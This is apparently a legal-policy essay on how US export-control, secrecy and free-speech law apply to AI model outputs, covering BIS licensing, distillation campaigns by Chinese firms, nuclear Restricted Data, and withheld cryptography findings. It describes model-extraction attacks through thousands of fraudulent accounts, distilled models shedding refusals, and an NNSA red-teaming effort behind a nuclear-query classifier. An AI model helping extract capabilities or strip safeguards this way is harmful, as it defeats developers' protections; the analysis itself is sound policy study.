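BIS could write a rule for models as well. Mayer Brown suggests the "0Y521" series, a holding category for items while BIS decides on a permanent classification. With a published entry, all developers would know which technical thresholds concern the government, instead of having to guess from a letter to one competitor. The entry would identify the controlled item but would not make remote use of it an export.

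BIS can send another letter in the meantime. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who stay out of the process, according to S&P Global. The weakness of the legal theory may not protect those developers much, because a company that receives a letter has to comply at once or risk penalties, and the government can withdraw the letter before a judge rules on the merits.

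The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority, but according to Mayer Brown it was still pending on June 30, 2026, five months after the House passed it. Congress could plausibly enact it as part of a defense bill, as it did with the Export Control Reform Act. The 2027 defense bills are H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), updated on July 24. The House passed its version in July, and the trade group ASA, in its update *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, expected no vote on a compromise until after the November midterm elections. It is unconfirmed whether either version includes the remote-access measure. If Congress enacts the measure, BIS will be able to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, but with entry 4E091 gone, it will still have to decide which models need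 a license, and for which users.

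## Does training a rival on a model's answers transfer controlled technology?

A foreign company that wants Fable 5's abilities cannot download its weights, but it can send the model a huge number of prompts and train its own model on the answers. US officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of doing this to American models, calling it theft and a threat to national security. Whether it is an export violation, though, depends on whether the answers are controlled technology and on who receives them.

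### From prompts to a second model

A company distilling a model first chooses which abilities to copy, then writes prompts that exercise them, often by varying one template thousands of times. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example that any customer might send once, a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and to show "complete and transparent reasoning".

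The company then collects the answers, throws out the poor ones and pairs each remaining answer with its prompt. It trains a model it already has (the student) to predict the stronger model's (the teacher's) answers from the prompts. After enough examples, the student responds to similar prompts much as the teacher would.

A useful set of model answers can be quite small. A Reuters investigation, republished by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

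Companies also collect training material from models besides answers to copy. Some want tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and training rewards successful attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as the reward. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. That reasoning may not match the calculation that produced the answer, but it can still teach a student model to work through problems in stages.

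### What the student gets

The student learns behavior, such as how to break a problem into parts or when to use a tool, and gains some of the teacher's skill at the tasks in the collection. It does not get the teacher's weights. Its own weights are different, and its architecture may be as well. The answers don't ordinarily reveal how the developer built the teacher.

The copy is also incomplete. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in April 2026 that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times). For example, a model trained on a million coding answers would probably not improve much in chemistry.

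Anthropic expects distilled models to lose the original model's safeguards, though it gives no test results. This is plausible because the distiller chooses the training examples and can leave out every refusal. The distilled model could then be less capable overall than the original but more likely to help with a cyberattack, which is a serious security concern.

### Are the answers technology for a listed item?

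A model is at least partly software, which counts as an item under the EAR, so answers used to train a student model are arguably technology for developing it.

Training examples are more like raw material than know-how. The Ohio engineer's drawing shows how to make part of a radar. Someone who read a million solved algebra problems would learn a lot of algebra but nothing about building a language model. The word "necessary" is also hard to apply, since a company can usually get algebra problems elsewhere and uses the teacher model's because they are cheaper or better.

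BIS could reply that the definition covers information in any form and does not require a human reader. The examples shape the student's weights, and this particular student would not exist without them. That reading is possible, but under it a schoolbook would also count as technology once someone trained a model on it. The answers that most plausibly count as technology for developing AI are those that give advice on how to design a training run, which a company might get from a single conversation.

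Even if the whole collection of answers is technology, the Commerce Control List controls it only if it is "required" for something on the list. Now that entry 4E091 is gone, no entry covers model weights as such, so answers used to train an ordinary general-purpose student model aren't required for anything listed. A student built for a narrow listed purpose, such as software to control a listed engine, could be an exception.

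The old entry would not have helped much anyway, because its main threshold was the amount of computation used in training. A teacher model's answers are hardly "required" for reaching that threshold, since companies distill models largely to use less computation.

A single answer in a collection can still be controlled because of its own content. If one of the million replies gives the complete turbine-blade method, that reply is technology for making the blade, whatever the company does with the rest.

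### Rules that do not depend on the list

The Entity List fits distillation better. BIS can require a license to send a company on the list anything subject to the EAR, so an answer would only have to be an item, not "required" for a listed item. Computer code qualifies most easily because it is software. If DeepSeek were on the list with a requirement that broad, an American provider could need a license to send it even an unpublished program that sorts names. A summary of a novel would not need a license because it is neither software nor technology. The requirement would still cover a good part of what distillers want, since coding was among the main targets of the campaigns Anthropic describes.

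Commerce has so far been reluctant to use this power against DeepSeek. In June, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that the department had held off listing DeepSeek to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, although an interagency committee had judged the company a national-security risk.

The catch-all rules are a poorer fit because they depend on what the exporter knows about weapons or military-intelligence uses. A provider usually knows very little about a customer that hides behind false accounts.

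BIS could supply the missing notice by sending each American provider an is-informed letter that names the companies it suspects of distillation and requires a license for any software or technology sent to them, including in answers. The letter would be easier to defend than the June 2026 order, because it would concern particular recipients and because answers, unlike the model, leave the country. It would still need a legal ground. The concern about foreign military intelligence behind the June order could support a letter about a distiller with ties to military intelligence users, but hardly one about a food-delivery company that wants a better coding assistant.

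All of these rules put the main duty on the exporter, which here is the company whose model someone is copying. Anthropic already refuses commercial access to customers in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but distillers got in with fraudulent accounts. A license requirement would not make those accounts easier to spot. Because civil liability is strict, the requirement could make Anthropic liable for transfers it had tried to prevent. BIS could be more lenient because of the fraud. It could also argue that the distiller, too, broke the rules by causing the release, but it would have trouble collecting a penalty in Beijing.

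### The evidence of large campaigns

The first public signs are from 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee it had evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026).

The same month, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1 percent of the total, but its campaign could still have done harm, given what the Shanghai researchers did with 5,000 answers.

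Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans, which is probably better evidence, since ordinary customers also upgrade quickly. Outsiders cannot check the attributions from what Anthropic published.

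Anthropic later described a larger case in a letter to two senators dated June 10, accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy office worker might exceed, so a provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending similar requests.

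Many people use false accounts for purposes other than distillation. Lawfare describes a Chinese market in resold access whose customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists. Anthropic found one reseller network that had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. The number of false accounts is therefore a poor measure of distillation, and attributing the exchanges takes some judgment.

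The White House made its own accusation on April 23 in NSTM-4, a memorandum from Kratsios to the heads of government departments and agencies. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" with tens of thousands of proxy accounts, but he named no companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists the memo's commitments: the administration would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these is a license requirement. In a cable, the State Department did name DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*.

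On July 22 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model, and of using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. By then, Fable 5 had been open to the public for only about three and a half weeks in total, from June 9 to 12 and again from July 1, and Kimi K3 was already out. Moonshot could have collected plenty of answers in that time, but it more likely used them to refine a model already well under way than to build one from the start.

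The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation on September 8, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also repeated the charge about Fable 5 and Kimi K3. They described the wrongdoing as a breach of the American companies' terms of use. They advised providers to look for suspicious patterns, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

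Some of the advisory's details are puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. R1 itself came out in January 2025, though the agencies may have had later versions of V3 and R1 in mind. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download. These oddities don't undermine the general charge, which several American companies had made independently, but they are a reason not to rely on any single line of the advisory.

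### What the accused say

Chinese officials have mostly responded on the companies' behalf. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory in September as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Moonshot did not reply to Johnson in July, and Alibaba did not reply to Reuters in June.

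The officials were less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters, but they made no concrete commitments. They are right that the technique is standard. American laboratories routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and Reuters states that distillation "is not illegal". Johnson says that American companies trained their models largely on other people's writing, often without consent or payment. This weakens the companies' moral complaint about distillation more than their complaint that it breaches a contract.

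### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation.

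The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. This is weak reasoning, since a company may collect a hundred million answers because they are cheap and still gain little from most of them. A better test would be to train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results, but the public accusations rest mainly on traffic. Just Security's article, which favors sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The September advisory added lists of models and skills but did not settle the question.

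Distillation probably saved these companies considerable time and money, especially in coding and step-by-step reasoning. But it cannot fully explain their progress, because the student model still has to be capable and backed by a great deal of computing power. Anthropic argues that because distillation needs this computing power, restricting chips also restricts distillation.

The advantage may also be fragile. Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

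### A bill aimed at the distiller

In April 2026, Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in the House. It avoids most of the difficulties above because it would punish companies that distill models without changing whether the models' answers are controlled. The bill borrows definitions of "export", "reexport" and "item" from export law but never uses them in its operative sections.

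The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also get around access controls or geographic restrictions, use fraudulent or unauthorized credentials, or violate terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train another model. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, their focus on particular abilities and coordination among accounts. Training that complies with the owner's terms is not an attack.

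Within 180 days of enactment, the State Department and other agencies would have to determine which foreign entities had carried out such attacks and which had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish the attackers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The President could then use the emergency-powers statute that underlies most US sanctions to block the attackers' property in the United States and prohibit Americans from dealing in it.

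The Entity List provision requires a committee of agencies to vote on whether to list offenders, but only for attacks that occur after the initial assessment is complete. The campaigns that Anthropic and the three agencies have already described would not trigger a vote. The President could impose sanctions for them but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because it gives the President something to bargain with.

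Critics object most to the bill's reliance on terms of service. These are private contracts that differ from company to company and can change often, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. Under the third condition, a French start-up that opened an account in its own name, paid its bills and trained a small model on the answers could count as an attacker if the provider's terms forbade it. The provider could create that risk by changing its terms online. The bill covers only foreign offenders, so an American start-up that did the same could be sued but not put on the list.

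The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which seems a better definition. It would still cover the campaigns Anthropic describes, which used thousands of false accounts, but would exclude the start-up. Supporters can answer that permission separates licensed use from taking, and that the government need not sanction every breach. But the government has less discretion over the public list than over the sanctions, and a company named on the list could lose customers even without being sanctioned. 何 also reports concern that the list requires too little evidence and could rest on the AI companies' own disclosures. The proposed remedy is a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The bill, by contrast, would bar State from publishing an AI company's confidential information without that company's permission.

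Sanctions would also create problems for Americans. Just Security mentions the screening burden on cloud companies and the US firms that have built products on Chinese models with published weights.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22. In June, Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, with the Commerce Department replacing the State Department as the lead agency (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen was still urging the government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A separate bipartisan bill would have federal experts write guidance for defending against distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

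The latest defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. None of its nine divisions is named after Huizenga's bill, although the last, "Other Matters", could contain it. The defense bill includes three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), and Congress was on track to pass them within days. Even without Huizenga's bill, Commerce can put a distiller on the Entity List under its existing powers.

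## Can an answer be a state secret if no government produced it?

Export rules allow a US citizen in Ohio to read a model's complete turbine-blade method and show it to American colleagues, and the EAR also allow him to publish it. Secrecy law can forbid all of this, but for nearly every subject it does not apply to text that a private company's model produces for a private customer. The main exception is nuclear technology.

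### What officials can classify

Under Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classification, an authorized official must conclude that disclosure could damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The information must also belong to one of the order's categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. A good missile design from a chatbot could meet these conditions, but it would fail the requirement that the information be "owned by, produced by or for", or under the control of, the US government.

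The order defines "control" as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, so an agency does not gain control of a company's text by reading it and finding it alarming.

This holds even if the answer matches a real secret. Suppose the Air Force has a classified study of a radar's blind spot, and a model calculates the same blind spot from published physics. The study stays classified, but the order doesn't give any official the power to classify the model's answer.

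Training text from the web probably includes some leaked documents. A leak does not declassify anything, so a model that repeats a leaked cable produces text that is still classified. But the order mainly binds officials and contractors, who sign agreements to protect what they see. The Espionage Act covers everyone else, and prosecutors generally have to prove something about the defendant's state of mind, which would be hard if a provider did not know the cable was in its training data.

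### When the government is the customer

If the Air Force hires a company to use a model to analyze radars, the model's answers are information produced for the government, and officials can classify them.

Training a model on classified documents has a similar effect. Under the order's rules on "derivative classification", anyone who paraphrases classified information, or generates it "in new form", must carry over the original markings. A model's summary of a secret report is therefore secret without any new decision by an official. But a model ordinarily keeps no record of its sources, so it is hard to know when an answer draws on the report. The cautious course is to treat the weights and every answer as classified at the level of the most secret document in the training data.

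Safety tests can also fall under the order. In October 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). An answer that a model gives an official during such a test is at least arguably produced for the government. The order does not cover an identical answer that the model later gives a customer.

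### Secret from the moment it exists

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, regardless of who owns it. The category covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. Information doesn't have to be marked to qualify, so lawyers call it "born secret".

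Read literally, this covers a lecture on how a power station's reactor works. Such a lecture is lawful because the government has declassified most of that field since the 1950s.

The Atomic Energy Act lacks much of what protects a model's answer under export law. Its definition of Restricted Data does not exclude published information or fundamental research. It also has no test like the EAR's "required", so a flawed bomb design is still data concerning a bomb. The recipient need not be foreign. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that it is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" break the act.

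The Energy Department has used its power over private work sparingly. In 2001 it announced that some privately generated information about SILEX, an Australian laser process for enriching uranium, was Restricted Data. Officials had examined the technology first, so in practice someone in government usually has to recognize even information that is "born secret."

### The hydrogen-bomb article

The one major court test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer with no security clearance, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, read public sources and figured out how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article and sent the department a copy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

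The government conceded that much of the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren accepted this argument with evident reluctance and in March issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

The magazine appealed, but no higher court decided whether Warren was right. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, since it had nothing left to protect, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. Warren's ruling therefore remains a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other courts are free to ignore.

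### A model in Morland's position

Zhang and Henderson think that a model's synthesis of public sources would very probably count as communicating Restricted Data. They are right about the definition, because a text that explains for the first time how the parts of a weapon work together is data concerning its design, whoever or whatever produced it. The *Stagg* ruling on combining public items interprets the ITAR, so it does not help interpret the definition of Restricted Data.

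Their case for holding the developer liable is less convincing. They read Warren as inferring the magazine's "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the article, and suggest that a court could make the same inference about an AI company, especially one that has publicly warned of nuclear risks. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to models posing such risks. But by the time Warren ruled, the editors had the exact text and the department had told them what was wrong with it. An AI provider learns what its model told a customer only afterward, if at all. A general warning about future models hardly amounts to reason to believe that a particular answer to a particular customer will injure the country.

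As under export law, that defense gets much weaker if the company knows that a certain line of questioning extracts a weapon design but leaves the model online without fixing it.

The remedy would also be different. Warren could forbid one article, but a judge dealing with a model would have to forbid a kind of answer, by ordering the company to install a filter or withdraw the model. Neither is possible once the weights are published. Zhang and Henderson suggest that published weights might themselves be born secret if anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, whereas with a private model that the company filters, only the outputs might be secret. The 1979 case does not go nearly that far, although the statute's phrase "all data concerning" is broad enough to allow the argument.

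A company that wants to obey the Atomic Energy Act has trouble finding out whether an answer is Restricted Data. Hardly anyone outside the weapons program knows which facts are secret, and an official who confirms that a design is correct reveals part of the secret.

### A filter built without the secrets

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, partly worked around this. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let the company's staff see it. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier.

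The agency couldn't share its secrets and the company couldn't share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

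The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that the classifier rarely makes them. The three percentages imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were weapons queries, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in fifty would raise no false alarms in a sample that size about a fifth of the time. In real use, Anthropic's classifier did flag harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, though a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together recognized them as discussion of current events. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that it was running.

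Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the effort security theater. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to stop. But Morland never saw any either, nor did John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information and, according to Zhang and Henderson, had his work classified. Khlaaf's objection does identify a gap in the evidence, because the published results measure how well the classifier recognizes questions, not whether Claude could have answered them correctly.

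A flag is also not a legal finding, because the classifier sorts conversations by topic and apparent purpose. It can stop an answer without anyone deciding whether the answer is Restricted Data. This works because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to build a nuclear weapon. It would probably work less well for questions about a cracked turbine blade, which many people have innocent reasons to ask.

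### Nuclear help for foreigners, and secret patents

Much nuclear knowledge is unclassified but still restricted. Under 10 CFR Part 810, the Energy Department controls unclassified technology and assistance that Americans provide to foreign nuclear programs, including civilian ones. Like export control, the rule covers consulting and training as well as documents, and excludes public information, the results of fundamental research and transfers to green card holders. Americans may help with most civilian reactor work in countries on an approved list, such as Canada, without asking first. They need specific permission for China, and for sensitive work such as enrichment almost anywhere.

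A model that gives a Chinese reactor builder unpublished advice on its fuel design could involve the provider in a Part 810 violation, even though none of the advice is classified. The provider's best defense would be that the advice was public. If it was not, the provider would find it harder than under the ITAR to argue that the rule doesn't cover automated advice, because Part 810 expressly mentions consulting.

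Patent secrecy orders can cover any subject, nuclear or not. The patent office had a little over 6,000 in force in 2022. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. But the office ordinarily learns of an invention only when someone applies for a patent. If an engineer asks a model for a new blade alloy, applies for a patent and names herself as inventor, the office can order her to keep the alloy secret. If she never applies, the model's answer stays outside the patent secrecy system.

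In 1978 the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew the order within months after academics protested.

### The silence of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency told operators of systems holding classified information to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) explained part of the reason. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings,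 and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

Anthropic had published comparable work twice that year. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. At the end of November, Anthropic released research on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, stresses that the withheld findings are separate from that research and affect standards in use today. That is probably why the companies did not publish them.

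Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). One of them said Anthropic's pause began in October. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work using AI, give it a first look at significant findings and limit what commercial users could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

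VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had paused. VandeHei compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" but named no law as its basis.

### Which law could have required it?

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover cryptography. A secrecy order requires a patent application, which nobody would expect for a mathematical flaw. That leaves classification, export control and one criminal statute.

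Executive Order 13526 does not apply, because the companies found the weaknesses themselves. It would apply if they had done the work under a government contract, but the joint statement describes their own testing before release. Officials can classify what the government adds, such as the NSA's analysis of how serious a weakness is, and can make anyone they brief sign a secrecy agreement. Soghoian (2026) may be referring to such agreements in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, which says that those who know are, "as I understand it, sworn to secrecy". Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. If it did, the classification of its own file would not extend to the companies' discovery.

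Export controls could have restricted private sharing of the findings. The Commerce Control List covers products designed to defeat encryption and the technology required for them, so explaining an unpublished attack to a foreign colleague might require a license. But the EAR do not stop a company from publishing technology. They might still have covered a working attack program, because some encryption software remains subject to them after publication, but not a paper setting out the mathematics. The ITAR are stricter about publication, but to apply them the State Department would have to show that a weakness in a public standard is technical data for some military or intelligence system on the Munitions List.

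The criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 798, comes closest. It forbids publishing classified information about a cryptographic system "of the United States or any foreign government". It defines classified information as whatever an agency has "specifically designated" for limited distribution on national-security grounds, and does not require the government to own it. Federal agencies use the same public algorithms as everyone else, so the NSA could try designating the findings and warning the companies not to publish. That would be an aggressive reading, because an algorithm in every web browser is hard to call a system "of the United States", and the statute punishes disclosure of designated information without giving agencies any new power to designate a private company's mathematics. Such an attempt would also run into the free-speech rules against stopping publication in advance.

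None of these laws clearly required the companies to keep quiet, so they most likely agreed to. OpenAI's Sam Altman sounded content with that. In the interview that Geo News quotes, he said that who sees such work, and when, is a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make". But such agreement is not entirely free, because Commerce had shown in June that it could shut down a company's best models with one letter, and executives would still have remembered that in October.

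Voluntary limits on publication have precedents. In 1981, after the Davida affair, a study group of academics and NSA officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency for review before publication. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts a more consequential case from 1940, when physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water.

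Silence probably would not work as well now. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The joint statement itself says that American laboratories are not the only ones. Still, even a few months would help people replace vulnerable encryption, provided they know what to replace.

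The government would need a firmer legal basis than a request to make clearances compulsory. A clearance normally gives someone access to the government's secrets, and requiring one for private mathematics assumes that the mathematics is already restricted. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to classify AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. Such a law could let the government classify the work of the laboratories' foreign staff and forbid them to see it, an outcome that some non-American cryptographers already fear, according to one of the Reuters sources.

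## Do free-speech rights limit controls on what a model may say?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". If Congress required clearances for private cryptography research, or BIS required licenses for a model's answers, someone would almost certainly challenge the rule on that ground. No court has decided how the amendment applies to an export license for a model's answers. The nearest precedents concern people who wanted to share aerospace know-how, encryption programs and gun designs. Most of those cases ended without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

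### A license to communicate

A prior restraint stops speech before anyone hears it. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterward, so the government must overcome a heavy presumption against them. The injunction against *The Progressive* was a prior restraint on one article. A licensing rule goes further because everyone who wants to speak about the subject must get an official's permission first.

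An export license for an unpublished drawing or a page of instructions is permission to communicate, so it raises a free-speech problem that a license for a machine tool does not. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit judges were suspicious of such licensing because speakers may censor themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office, and because officials with wide discretion can suppress speech they dislike without anyone noticing.

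Courts also ask why the government is restricting the speech. If a rule targets speech because of its message, they usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and the least restrictive means. If the rule's purpose is unrelated to the message, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a burden on speech no greater than necessary. The government often wins under intermediate scrutiny but seldom under strict scrutiny.

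### Aerospace advice

The earliest of the export cases is *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). An American aerospace firm had agreed to give a French company technical help with tape wrapping, a manufacturing technique. The State Department refused a license, and the firm sent the information anyway. The trial court fined the firm $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a suspended two-year sentence that included ten weekends in custody, according to Judge Ely's appeal opinion.

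The appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had read the ITAR too broadly. It held that the rules covered only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter violated the rules only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court thought that, read this way, the rules controlled the conduct of helping a foreign company obtain weapons and did not interfere with protected speech. The State Department adopted the narrower reading in 1984. *Edler* remains a precedent in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based.

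The Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) applied *Edler* to different speakers. The government could require a license from a firm that had contracted to help a foreign arms maker, and probably from someone using technical data to promote a sale. But it generally could not require one from a person with no connection to a foreign enterprise, such as a university lecturer who merely had reason to believe that a foreigner might take the information home and use it to make weapons.

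An AI provider doesn't quite fit any of these descriptions, because it has a contract with its foreign user but usually doesn't know what the user makes. A provider that adapts its model for a foreign missile company is in Edler's position, while one whose model answers a stranger's question about a cracked casting is closer to the lecturer. Charging for the answer should not matter much, since the Department of Justice concluded that technical information does not become "commercial speech", which receives less protection, just because someone sells it.

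*Edler* did not establish a right to export public information. *First amendment and ITARs* (1993), a mailing-list message, quotes a later Ninth Circuit decision about an exporter who sent data abroad that anyone could request under the Freedom of Information Act. The court cited *Edler* in rejecting his First Amendment defense. A provider whose model paraphrases a library book is therefore safer relying on the ITAR's public-domain exclusion than on the First Amendment.

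### Encryption code

In the early 1990s, the Munitions List included encryption software, and the State Department decided who could export it. In 1994, Philip Karn, a programmer, asked whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several encryption programs. The department said the book was not controlled. He then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department said he needed a license.

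Karn sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Judge Charles Richey assumed that the code was speech but found that the government's reason for controlling it had nothing to do with any ideas it expressed. Officials worried that foreign targets would use the diskette to hide their communications from American intelligence. Richey therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the control. He refused to consider Karn's argument that foreigners could already get the same code from the internet, because he regarded that as a foreign-policy judgment for the President.

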